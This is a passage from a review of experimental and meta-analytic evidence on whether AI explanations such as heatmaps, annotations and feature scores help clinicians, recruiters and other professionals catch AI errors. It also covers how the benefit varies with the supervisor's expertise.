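The heatmaps helped those radiologists mainly by reducing under-reliance, and a study of brain scans suggests that annotations can do the same. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 doctors and medical trainees from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each person read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. Annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on the harder scans that showed a bleed.

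*The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in October 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and that the AI was right on 80% of the scans. Compared with no AI, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. As a hypothetical example, a doctor who was right 80% of the time without AI would be right about 88% of the time with this advice.

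That figure is weaker support for explanation than it seems. It compares annotated advice with no advice, so it includes any effect the prediction would have had without annotations. It also covers only correct advice, so it cannot show whether annotations helped anyone catch a mistake.

The finding that under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance also depends partly on the AI's accuracy, since four in five of its predictions were correct. But the pattern also appears in other specialties. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI and heart recordings. The professionals made their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice, which raised their accuracy by only 2 points on average. They ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, and ignoring good advice did more damage.

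These results complicate the case for explanation, because professionals who mostly reject good advice would make fewer errors even with a merely persuasive explanation.

### Explanations that add little to the prediction

In other experiments, professionals benefited from the AI's prediction but hardly at all from the explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was too small to rule out chance.

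In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The clinicians judged 65 images without AI, then 65 with an AI model's estimates, then 65 with both its estimates and explanations. The explanations compared parts of the scan with parts of images from the model's training data, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like others seen at 30 weeks.

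The AI's estimates cut the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations cut it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement could easily be chance (p = .6). The AI's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average using its estimates alone. Explanations made them slightly more confident, but did not lead them to rely on the AI significantly more or at more appropriate times.

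Individual results varied widely around the averages, and some clinicians became less accurate. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, but those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped had usually improved. With ten participants, this correlation is only suggestive. If the pattern holds in larger studies, a deployer could let supervisors try explanations and switch them off if they find them unhelpful.

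### Why heatmaps help in some tasks and not in others

One possible reason is that people can check some marked regions by eye and not others. A factory worker can compare a coloured patch on a circuit board with the same place on a picture of a faultless board and see within seconds that a component is missing, without knowing how the AI works. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a chest X-ray, but still has to decide whether the shadow there is a lesion. For the patients with respiratory failure, a clinician may not be able to tell whether the cause is pneumonia or heart failure, even from a heatmap over the correct part of the lung. The ultrasound images have no single spot to check, and clinicians used almost three features per image on average to make their own estimates.

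The results fit this order well, since the catch rate rose clearly only for circuit boards, where checking was easiest. They also fit Fok and Weld's theory of verification and the maze experiments with lay participants.

The other possible reason is that only some explanations reveal the AI's error. A heatmap can expose a false alarm, as with the bleed detector, but is much less useful when the AI has missed something. The factory's heatmaps may have been better in this respect. They marked deviations from a faultless board, so a missing component could stand out even when the overall score stayed above 90.

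But an explanation can fail to help even when it makes the AI's error visible. The heatmaps from Jabbour and colleagues' biased model showed its error about as openly as a heatmap can, and the clinicians gained little. To use that clue, they had to know that a heatmap over bone was a bad sign and conclude that the rating was unreliable. They then still had to make the diagnosis themselves, whereas someone inspecting a circuit board finds the right answer by noticing the AI's error.

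Both conditions therefore seem to matter, and a deployer can test for them before buying. It can show a few of its staff some of the AI's known mistakes, each with its heatmap, and see whether they can work out the right answer from the marked region. However, this explanation of the results comes after the fact, and the experiments differ in many other ways. For example, the factory workers knew the products well and were already catching 86% of the AI's errors without help. A better test would give the same professionals checkable and uncheckable heatmaps for the same AI.

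### When a better AI gets less attention

Professionals also adjust their effort to the quality of the AI. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* first presents a theoretical model of this. A recruiter can either make the effort to find out for certain whether a candidate is suitable or rely on the AI's signal, and investigates only when the signal leaves enough doubt. If the AI is useless, the recruiter always investigates and is always right, while a perfect AI makes investigation unnecessary. In between, the recruiter trusts some signals that turn out to be wrong, so a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions.

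To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and select the candidates with enough mathematical ability for a software job. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so every decision had a right answer. The experiment varied only the AI, which gave no explanations. Some recruiters worked alone, and the others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always. Those with an AI knew what accuracy to expect. The table shows estimates for the last 32 applications, adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics.

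| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's advice followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Recruiters' decisions right | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

The study's best-known finding, that recruiters did worse with the better of the two imperfect AIs, rests on thin evidence. The share of right decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = .52). The difference was larger on a ten-point scale that gives more credit for confident right answers, but its statistical significance was borderline (p between .05 and .06).

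The effect on time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, who spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. It is more accurate to say that the weaker AI made recruiters work harder than that the stronger one made them less attentive.

Recruiters' errors came from overruling the AI as well as from inattention. Those with the 85% accurate AI were right 74% of the time, though they could have matched its accuracy by always following it. Like the doctors who rejected good advice, they lost more accuracy by overruling the AI when it was right than they gained by overruling it when it was wrong.

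The difference in time supports the economic models' assumption that supervisors adjust how much care they take based on how good they think the AI is. The experiment did not test whether an explanation can change that impression.

### An AI that gets worse

The recruiters knew their AI's accuracy from the start, but a supervisor at work may have to notice for themselves that it has changed. A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested this with 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with the help of an AI (summarised in Neely, 2026, *A human in the loop is not a control*). The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. In the last block, they also mismatched the audio and visual cues.

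The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so every right answer required disagreeing with it, and the physicians answered wrongly in about four cases out of ten. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, while 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

A calculation with invented assumptions suggests why a drop in an AI's accuracy is hard to notice. Suppose a physician who is right 80% of the time alone works on yes-or-no cases with an AI whose mistakes are unrelated to the physician's own. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the two disagree in 26% of cases. If its accuracy drops to 60%, they disagree in 44%. Over 20 cases, disagreements rise from about five to nine. Without feedback, the physician cannot tell whether the additional disagreements are the AI's mistakes or their own.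 For a physician who is right only 60% of the time, disagreement would rise from 42% to 48%, which hardly anyone would notice.

One group of physicians had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to keep people from following the AI without thinking. It didn't improve performance, and in the last block this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

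The trial varied the AI's reliability and the order of work, so it does not show whether an explanation would have revealed the decline. Explanations of single outputs seem poorly suited to revealing it, and the researchers suggest systemic oversight by the organisation. Neely also proposes mixing cases with known errors among the ordinary ones and measuring how often reviewers catch the errors.

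### What explanations cost in time

In these experiments, heatmaps added little or no time. The factory workers and the radiologists were about as fast with them as without. Senoner and colleagues left six workers and two radiologists who had run out of time out of the main analysis, which could hide a small slowdown, but the gains in accuracy remained when they included these people. Nicolson's clinicians took 19.6 seconds per image with explanations and 17.2 without. With only ten clinicians, this 14% increase could be due to chance.

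Explanations did not save time either. Doctors who saw correct annotated advice on brain scans were 1.8 seconds faster per scan than doctors without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yesil suggests that checking the annotations took up any time they might have saved. These results are compatible with the argument for explanation, which only requires that care stays the same, but explanations probably won't help a hospital get through its worklist faster.

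If heatmaps had added ten seconds to each chest X-ray in Senoner and colleagues' experiment, nearly doubling the reading time, radiologists would have spent about 2.8 more hours on 1,000 X-rays and raised about 80 fewer false alarms. That is roughly two minutes for each false alarm avoided, which is worthwhile if a false alarm would otherwise lead to a CT scan.

Explanations take much more of supervisors' time per error caught when errors are rare. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases and an explanation raises the catch rate by ten points, supervisors catch one more error per 1,000 cases. At 2.4 additional seconds per case, catching that error takes 40 minutes. (The error rate here is invented, and the other two figures combine results from different experiments.) That is worthwhile for a missed bleed in the skull, but not for a mislabelled invoice. If the explanation doesn't raise the catch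 rate, as may have happened with the biased model, the extra time is wasted.

A heatmap takes one glance, but written explanations can take much longer, as they did in the loan experiment with lay participants. Measuring seconds per image also leaves out some of a doctor's extra work, such as opening a separate window or recording why they overruled the AI. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) looks at efficiency more broadly, investigating how explanations affect ophthalmologists' diagnosis and treatment work and how well the explanations fit into it.

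### From test cases to patients

None of these experiments measured patient outcomes. Jabbour and colleagues used case descriptions, and the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment answered a single yes-or-no question about each X-ray in an online survey. Radiologists at work can look at older scans, ask a colleague or order another test, which gives the hospital more chances to correct the AI's mistake. But they also face interruptions, tiredness and the threat of a lawsuit. Neely doubts that staff who approve an AI's output fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment.

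In both of Senoner and colleagues' experiments, 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, which is more than the participants would normally see. The comparison between the two groups is fair because both saw the same images. But people who rarely find anything may look less carefully at the next image, and these results don't show how much a heatmap would help them.

Many of the participants were not yet specialists. In the brain-scan study, 75 of the 125 were novices, and 38% of the physicians in the heart-sound trial were still in training. Including less experienced participants can make annotations look more useful than they would be to specialists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an earlier experiment in which annotated chest X-rays clearly helped doctors in internal and emergency medicine but helped radiologists only slightly.

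An experiment cannot detect over-reliance if the AI's advice is always correct, as it was in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*.

Nearly all this evidence concerns images, but professionals increasingly read text written by language models. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) point out that studies of these models in medicine have mainly assessed whether the diagnoses were correct and neglected how the models' explanations affect physicians' decisions. A written explanation of a diagnosis has no marked region that a doctor can compare with a picture of a healthy patient, so the success of heatmaps in the factory is a poor guide to how written explanations will affect doctors' decisions.

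## Results pooled across studies

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Because experiments score people on different scales, researchers first convert each result into a standardised effect size. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary within a group. The usual version, Hedges' g, includes a small correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

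*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) includes an experiment in which people judged from a photo whether a meal was above a certain fat content. People who saw the AI's answers were right 68% of the time, and those who also saw explanations were right 74% of the time. The standard deviation was about 12 percentage points, so this six-point gain was an effect size of 0.5. With the same spread, an effect size of 0.1 would be a gain of just over one point. The conversion differs between experiments. In one on insulin doses, an eight-point gain gave an effect size of 1.36 because individual scores varied much less.

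### Two comparisons

Researchers can compare people who get explained AI advice with people who get no AI advice, or with people who get the same advice without an explanation. A gain over no AI advice may come entirely from the advice. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation and so tests the fourth premise of the argument for explanation.

Schemmer and colleagues made both comparisons with the nine suitable articles they found in early 2022. Haag (2026) repeated the comparisons with 27 articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Both meta-analyses cover tasks in which each decision is either right or wrong. The table gives the average effect sizes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

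| | Explained AI against no AI | Explained AI against unexplained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79), 5,083 people | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30), 999 people |
| Haag | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76), 4,589 people | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), 7,706 people |

If scores varied as much as they did in the meal experiment, Haag's averages would mean that AI with explanations raises scores by about six percentage points over no AI, but by only about one point over AI without explanations. Most of the benefit seems to come from the AI's answer.

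The two meta-analyses agree closely, but they share some experiments, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one. Schemmer and colleagues also count a confidence score as an explanation, while in some of the experiments in Haag's meta-analysis, the "unexplained" group saw a confidence score.

The effects also vary widely around these averages. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect of adding an explanation in a new experiment could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. With the meal experiment's spread, that range runs from a loss of seven points to a gain of nine. Haag found that five unusual results caused most of the variation in the newer data, and that removing them barely changed the average, at 0.10. But unusual results may come from the tasks where explanations help or harm most, so a deployer should not simply disregard them.

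Haag also compared kinds of explanation. Feature attribution had an average effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance. A hospital therefore has no good reason to prefer one of these formats in general.

### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist. A study scored badly if, for example, its authors dropped participants after assigning them to groups, or did not describe how they assigned them. Haag rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and 4 as high risk.

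Studies with a higher risk of bias reported a larger benefit from adding an explanation. The benefit averaged 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk ones, differences larger than chance would readily explain (p = .02). When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15), so it was no longer clearly above zero.

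Only four studies were high-risk, and something other than their flaws may explain their large effects. But the low-risk studies are informative by themselves. Their interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14, and with the meal experiment's spread, even an effect of 0.14 would be less than two percentage points. When comparing explained AI with no AI, Haag found no sign that weaker studies exaggerate the benefit.

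Haag pooled accuracy but not decision time, so these results don't show how much explanations help when people take equal care with and without them. If reading each explanation took ten seconds (an invented figure) and explanations led to one more right decision in 100, each additional right decision would take about 17 minutes of the supervisor's time.

### People and AI together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked whether people working with an AI do better than the better of the two alone. They pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. One experiment can supply several effect sizes if it has several groups or measures.

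On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). When people were better alone, working with the AI improved their performance by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

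Explanations made no clear difference. The average shortfall was 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without. This is weaker evidence than Haag's comparison of explained with unexplained advice, because the experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that researchers should put less effort into explanations and more into how to divide work between people and AI.

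Most of those experiments predate today's language models. The same team has since extended the work to generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, which supplied 1,955 effect sizes. The results were similar. People working with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35.

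In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone than experiments without one (p = .002). This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. The gains were also larger when the AI was better than people at the task, and experiments with explanations may have used stronger AIs or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say it doesn't establish causes.

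### Finding out who was right

Explanations may help only people who find out afterwards whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that few experiments gave participants this outcome feedback. A typical participant made 30 decisions in one session and never learned which were right.

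Feedback is likely to matter because a radiologist who learns that the tool was wrong can recall its heatmap, and may come to recognise the heatmaps that go with mistakes. Without feedback, a radiologist has to guess which heatmaps suggest that the tool is wrong.

The next table compares the performance of people working with an AI to that of the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

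| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Without explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

Among experiments with explanations, results were better by 0.60 in those with feedback than in those without (interval 0 to 0.94). Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is, but they call their re-analysis "by no means definitive".

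The positive estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. No experiment in the 74 papers randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have had better results for other reasons. The paper refers to ten studies with feedback but lists 11 publications, and it reports 172 effect sizes with explanations, whereas the original meta-analysis has 142.

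The difference of 0.60 also comes from comparing feedback with no feedback among people who all had explanations, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding explanations. A hospital that already gives feedback would need to compare 0.30 with −0.02 to see whether explanations would add anything. The intervals for those two estimates overlap heavily.

Bansal and colleagues' experiments included both feedback and explanations, so their good results count towards the 0.30. But people did about as well without the explanations, when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The explanations that Marusich and colleagues tested did not improve accuracy either, even with feedback after every decision.

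Explanations may therefore help only when people also get feedback, but this has not been established. An experiment could test it by randomly assigning people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither. Berger and colleagues also warn that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. Hospitals have an advantage over lenders because they can often tell a radiologist within days what surgery or a second scan revealed.

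### Explainability and trust

Many developers offer explanations to make people trust a system. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a weak correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust. Differences in explainability are associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust. Results varied considerably between studies, and most studies measured trust with questionnaires, which do not show whether people followed the AI.

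Even a strong correlation would not show that explanations reduce harm. Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, and Atf and Lewis warn that people may trust a system that is not trustworthy. Someone who trusts an AI more will tend to accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) discuss this danger in *Explanations considered harmful* as the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice creates misplaced trust.

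Schemmer and colleagues report that participants in the meal experiment spotted the AI's mistakes better when it showed them similar examples, but they preferred and trusted explanations in the form of rules. A hospital that chose by asking its staff which type they trusted would have picked the one that was worse for catching errors.

Too little trust can also do harm, as it did when doctors rejected good advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore proposes giving people reasons supporting the AI's answer only when their trust is low, to reduce under-reliance without increasing over-reliance as much.

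### What an average can hide

An average effect near zero can mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help in some experiments and hurt in others. Haag sorted explanations by format rather than by whether people could use them to check the answer, so these averages cannot show whether the pattern from the experiments with lay participants holds more widely.

Opposite effects can also cancel within one experiment. Schemmer and colleagues describe a study in which people used an AI to help them find toxic online comments. Accuracy was about 52% with or without explanations, but people who saw explanations tended to miss more toxic comments and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. Explanations would therefore help a website mainly trying to avoid censorship and hurt one mainly trying to stop abuse.

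The same can happen with right and wrong AI outputs. In an invented example, an AI is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases, and an explanation makes people accept 6 percentage points more of its right answers and 14 points more of its wrong ones. They override 42 fewer right answers and miss 42 more errors. Accuracy does not change, so the experiment adds an effect size of zero to the average. But if missing an error is five times as harmful as overriding a right answer, harm rises by the equivalent of 168 overridden right answers.

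If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong in only 50 of 1,000 cases, they would override 57 fewer right answers and miss 7 more errors, and harm would fall by 22 units. Neither Haag nor Schemmer and colleagues pooled catch rates and false override rates separately, so a deployer cannot use their averages to predict the effect on harm. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that future experiments also report measures that weight each kind of error by its cost.

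## How the right amount of explanation changes with expertise

Pooled averages also combine results from supervisors with very different levels of expertise. If an explanation helps trainees but slows specialists down, an experiment that includes both may show no effect.

Experts may need less explanation than novices because they can judge an output for themselves, while novices need help to make up for what they don't know. But experts may instead need more, because they can use details that mean nothing to other people and may overload novices.

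All four claims could be true at once, because "more" can refer to different information and "expert" to different kinds of expertise. For example, a radiologist can recognise a bleed but may not know that the tool mistakes calcium for blood, while an engineer may know why the tool makes that mistake but be unable to spot it on the scan.

### The expertise reversal effect

Psychologists who study teaching have found a similar problem. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003), in *The expertise reversal effect*, reviewed evidence that teaching methods which work very well for beginners can stop working, or even do harm, once learners know more. They explain this by the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about. Searching for the next step in an equation can fill a beginner's working memory, and a worked solution removes the need to search. Someone who knows the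 method gains little from the worked solution but still has to read it and match it to what they already know.

The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out that "expertise" in this context means narrow knowledge of a specific task, not professional mastery. By that standard, a radiologist with twenty years' experience is a beginner with a tool the hospital bought last week. The radiologist already knows what a bleed looks like, but would benefit from a description of the tool's usual mistakes.

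The effect also concerns how much people learn from teaching materials, whereas a supervisor has to decide whether an output is wrong. An explanation may contain evidence that even an experienced supervisor lacks, such as a prescription for blood thinners. So although the research is a reason to give experts less guidance, it is not a reason to leave out that evidence.

### Sound and complete explanations

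"More explanation" can mean two things, which *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes with terms from logic. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it truthfully describes the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system ("the whole truth"). If a bleed detector uses brightness, shape and position, an explanation that mentions only brightness is sound but incomplete. One that covers all three but replaces the real calculation with a simple rule is complete but less sound.

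Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people without a computer science background up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper, and scored what each person understood. The most sound version showed a sample of the 100 decision trees that had chosen the song, and the least sound showed a single rule about one feature, such as loudness. The more complete versions added a flow chart of the whole process and showed more of the listeners the system had matched to the participant by taste.

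People who got the most sound and complete explanations achieved three of the four highest scores. Most of those who got moderately sound and complete explanations, which the researchers had expected to work best, scored near the bottom. Sound but incomplete explanations, which left out the flow chart, also led to some of the worst scores. Complete but simplified explanations had the second-highest average score. Their readers thought they gave the most benefit for the effort but trusted them least.

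Kulesza and colleagues conclude that if people won't read a full explanation, designers should simplify its parts before leaving any out. Their study used groups of four or five people and a task in which nobody had to catch a harmful error, so it is only weak evidence for what would work in a hospital. Better understanding also doesn't guarantee better supervision. In the apartment experiments, people understood a pricing formula but overlooked its worst mistake.

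Every participant at some point assumed that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though everyone had a full list of its inputs. That mistake probably does carry over to radiologists, who could assume that a tool has used the patient's history because nothing on the heatmap suggests otherwise. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that one corrects what readers might wrongly infer from the other. For a radiologist, a line reading "image only, no patient record" might be enough.

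### Domain expertise

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct comparison of domain experts with other professionals. In the experiment, 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have much less training in doing so, each reviewed eight chest X-ray cases. Every case came with written findings and a suggested diagnosis, and in half of them arrows on the X-ray pointed to the evidence. The analysis covered six of the eight cases.

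The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = .042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = .12). The non-radiologists were right 87% of the time when they had arrows and the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, close to the radiologists' 88% when they had no arrows and the advice was labelled as coming from a human colleague.

This seems to support giving more explanation to people with less expertise, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the two p values. A calculation from those values shows that the gap of about two points between the groups' gains could easily be due to chance. The radiologists also had little room to improve, and on the hardest case the arrows seemed to help them considerably too. A hospital could reasonably conclude that both the difficulty of the case and the doctor's specialty matter.

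The advice was also correct in every case. The arrows may have helped the non-radiologists see the evidence, or may just have made them more likely to agree. In an earlier study with the same X-rays, doctors often failed to reject wrong advice.

*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* found similar gains for lung cancer specialists and other doctors. Ten of each predicted whether treatment would control the disease in ten real patients, first alone and then with an AI's prediction and feature scores explaining it. The share of patients with controlled disease whom they correctly identified rose from 68% to 83% for the specialists and from 77% to 90% for the other doctors. Everyone saw the prediction and explanation together, on a second look at the same patients, so the study can't show which group needed the explanation.

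#### Giving novices domain knowledge

Another approach is to supply the missing expertise along with the explanation. *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* tested this in peer-to-peer lending, where individuals lend money to strangers through a website. The researchers also gave people information that expert lenders consider important. A thesis on the same approach, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the added knowledge improved non-experts' performance and helped them judge the AI's explanations.

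This result suggests that if novices need more explanation, they may need it about the field in which the AI is used. Someone who learns that the AI gave great weight to a borrower's monthly instalment can't tell whether that is sensible without knowing what usually makes borrowers default. A sentence about lending may help that person more than another page about the model.

#### Teaching experts when to hand over

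Explanations can also show domain experts the limits of their judgement. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which professionals had to decide, case by case, whether to make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI whose answer they could not see. Before starting, half of them studied charts of how each feature generally affected the AI's predictions, but they got no explanations of individual cases.

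In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents each estimated the listing prices of four apartments. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10% of the listing price.

| | No explanation | General explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy the agents expected of themselves | 54% | 44% |
| Accuracy they achieved | 11% | 14% |
| Apartments delegated to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error of the final estimates | €335,000 | €184,000 |

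The charts did not make the agents significantly better at pricing apartments or at predicting the AI's estimates. They mainly changed the agents' confidence. The agents saw that they were less reliable than they had thought, so they handed the AI more of the apartments they would have priced badly. They would have done even better by delegating every apartment, since the AI's average error was about €114,000.

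The second experiment, in April 2025, analyzed results from 152 finance and insurance professionals, who were each given 30 loans. Those who saw the general explanation delegated 59% of their loans to the AI, compared with 54% for those who did not see it, and the resulting predictions were right 66% of the time, compared with 63%. The explanation reduced confidence mainly among people who said that the AI's approach differed from their own. This fits the idea that experts benefit from the parts of an explanation that contradict them, although participants reported the difference only after seeing the explanation.

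The correction sometimes made people more underconfident on the cases they were good at. On loans that about 80% of people judge correctly, average confidence fell from 70% to 66%. The researchers suggest AI training and feedback as remedies.

These experiments measure how well people divide up work, not how well they catch errors, because nobody could check or override a delegated prediction. They still matter for deciding how much explanation to give, since people read a general explanation once and it adds no work to each case. The estate agents were professionals, yet they priced only about one apartment in eight correctly from the information they had, so a deployer should measure its supervisors' accuracy on the actual task before treating them as experts.

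### Technical expertise

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) found that even people who understand AI can be misled by a bad explanation, in their own way. They showed videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to 96 students on a university AI course and 53 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming. The robots moved identically and differed only in how they explained their moves. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only announced each move, and the third displayed five unlabelled numbers.

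The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each available move was. They could show which move it preferred but not why. The AI students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. Many assumed the numbers would be useful for finding faults, including students who admitted they couldn't interpret the numbers.

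People without AI training also trusted the numbers more than was warranted. Some thought the robot had superior intelligence because they couldn't understand the display. But the group generally preferred plain announcements, which at least confirmed that the robot was doing what it said.

Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions, so the study doesn't show that technically trained supervisors miss more errors. Students on a course may also be more easily impressed than engineers who have spent years fixing such systems. The result still counts against the assumption that technical staff can safely receive any amount of raw detail. Before engineers rely on an internal score, they can check past cases to see whether the score differs when the system is wrong.

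A smaller difference in technical knowledge may not matter. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), 149 people reviewed online comments that an AI had labelled as toxic or harmless, with the ten most influential words highlighted. Previous experience with AI did not predict how much people used, trusted or understood the system. Older people and those more open to new ideas understood it slightly less well, but age and personality together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in understanding.

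Nearly all of these participants rated their experience between 1 and 4 on a ten-point scale, so the study provides little evidence about engineers. It suggests that a deployer need not distinguish between staff who have used a chatbot a few times and those who have used one often.

There may also be a growing gap within professions between newcomers who know a lot about AI but little about the field and older specialists who know the field but little about AI (Simkute, 2024, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*). Simkute's review found that specialists often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task. Pairing a newcomer with an older specialist to review the same errors might help both, but this is untested.

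### Familiarity with the system

Familiarity with a system changes with every week of use, so it is the hardest kind of expertise to design for. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) tested how first impressions affect this familiarity. Participants reviewed the outputs of an image classifier that explained its answers. The classifier was equally accurate for everyone, but some participants saw its mistakes at the beginning and others at the end.

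People who knew the subject and saw the system make mistakes early lost trust in it and did not fully regain that trust. Those who also knew the subject but first saw correct answers adjusted their trust as they watched the system perform. Novices tended to over-rely on the system. An expert's first week with a tool can therefore leave a lasting impression that has little to do with the tool's error rate.

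A hospital could respond by starting radiologists on past scans that include the tool's usual proportion of mistakes, and telling them after each scan whether the tool was right. No experiment described here has tested this introduction, but it follows from the finding on first impressions and the possible importance of feedback in the pooled results. Direct teaching has some support. In earlier work that Kulesza and colleagues summarise, people understood many of a recommender's subtleties after an instructor taught them how it worked, and those who understood it better also controlled it better.

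The expertise reversal effect suggests removing general explanations that supervisors already know as they become familiar with a tool. But an update can make their knowledge of the tool's mistakes obsolete, so the explanations should return with each new version. People who have learned that a tool is usually right may also stop looking closely, much as recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent less time on applications when their AI was more accurate.

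### Explanations that adapt to the reader

Software could adjust the amount of detail to each person's needs, but Nimmo and colleagues doubt this is worth pursuing for fine distinctions such as personality, which predicted little in their study. Their results don't rule out adapting to large differences, such as those between a radiologist and an engineer.

In *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues favour several targeted explanations over one comprehensive one. Their model is the doctor, who describes the same diagnosis differently to a colleague than to a patient. They also suggest that the required detail could rise with the risk. Simkute proposes adapting explanations to the user's expertise, the risk and the time pressure. Both proposals are sensible, but neither comes with evidence that the adapted explanations reduce errors.

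How an explanation is delivered may matter as much as how much detail it includes. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* describes an experiment that independently varied how much people were told about the data behind an AI system and whether they were told all at once or in stages. The most important finding was that the effect of the amount of detail depended on how it was delivered, so advice about the amount can be wrong if it ignores delivery.

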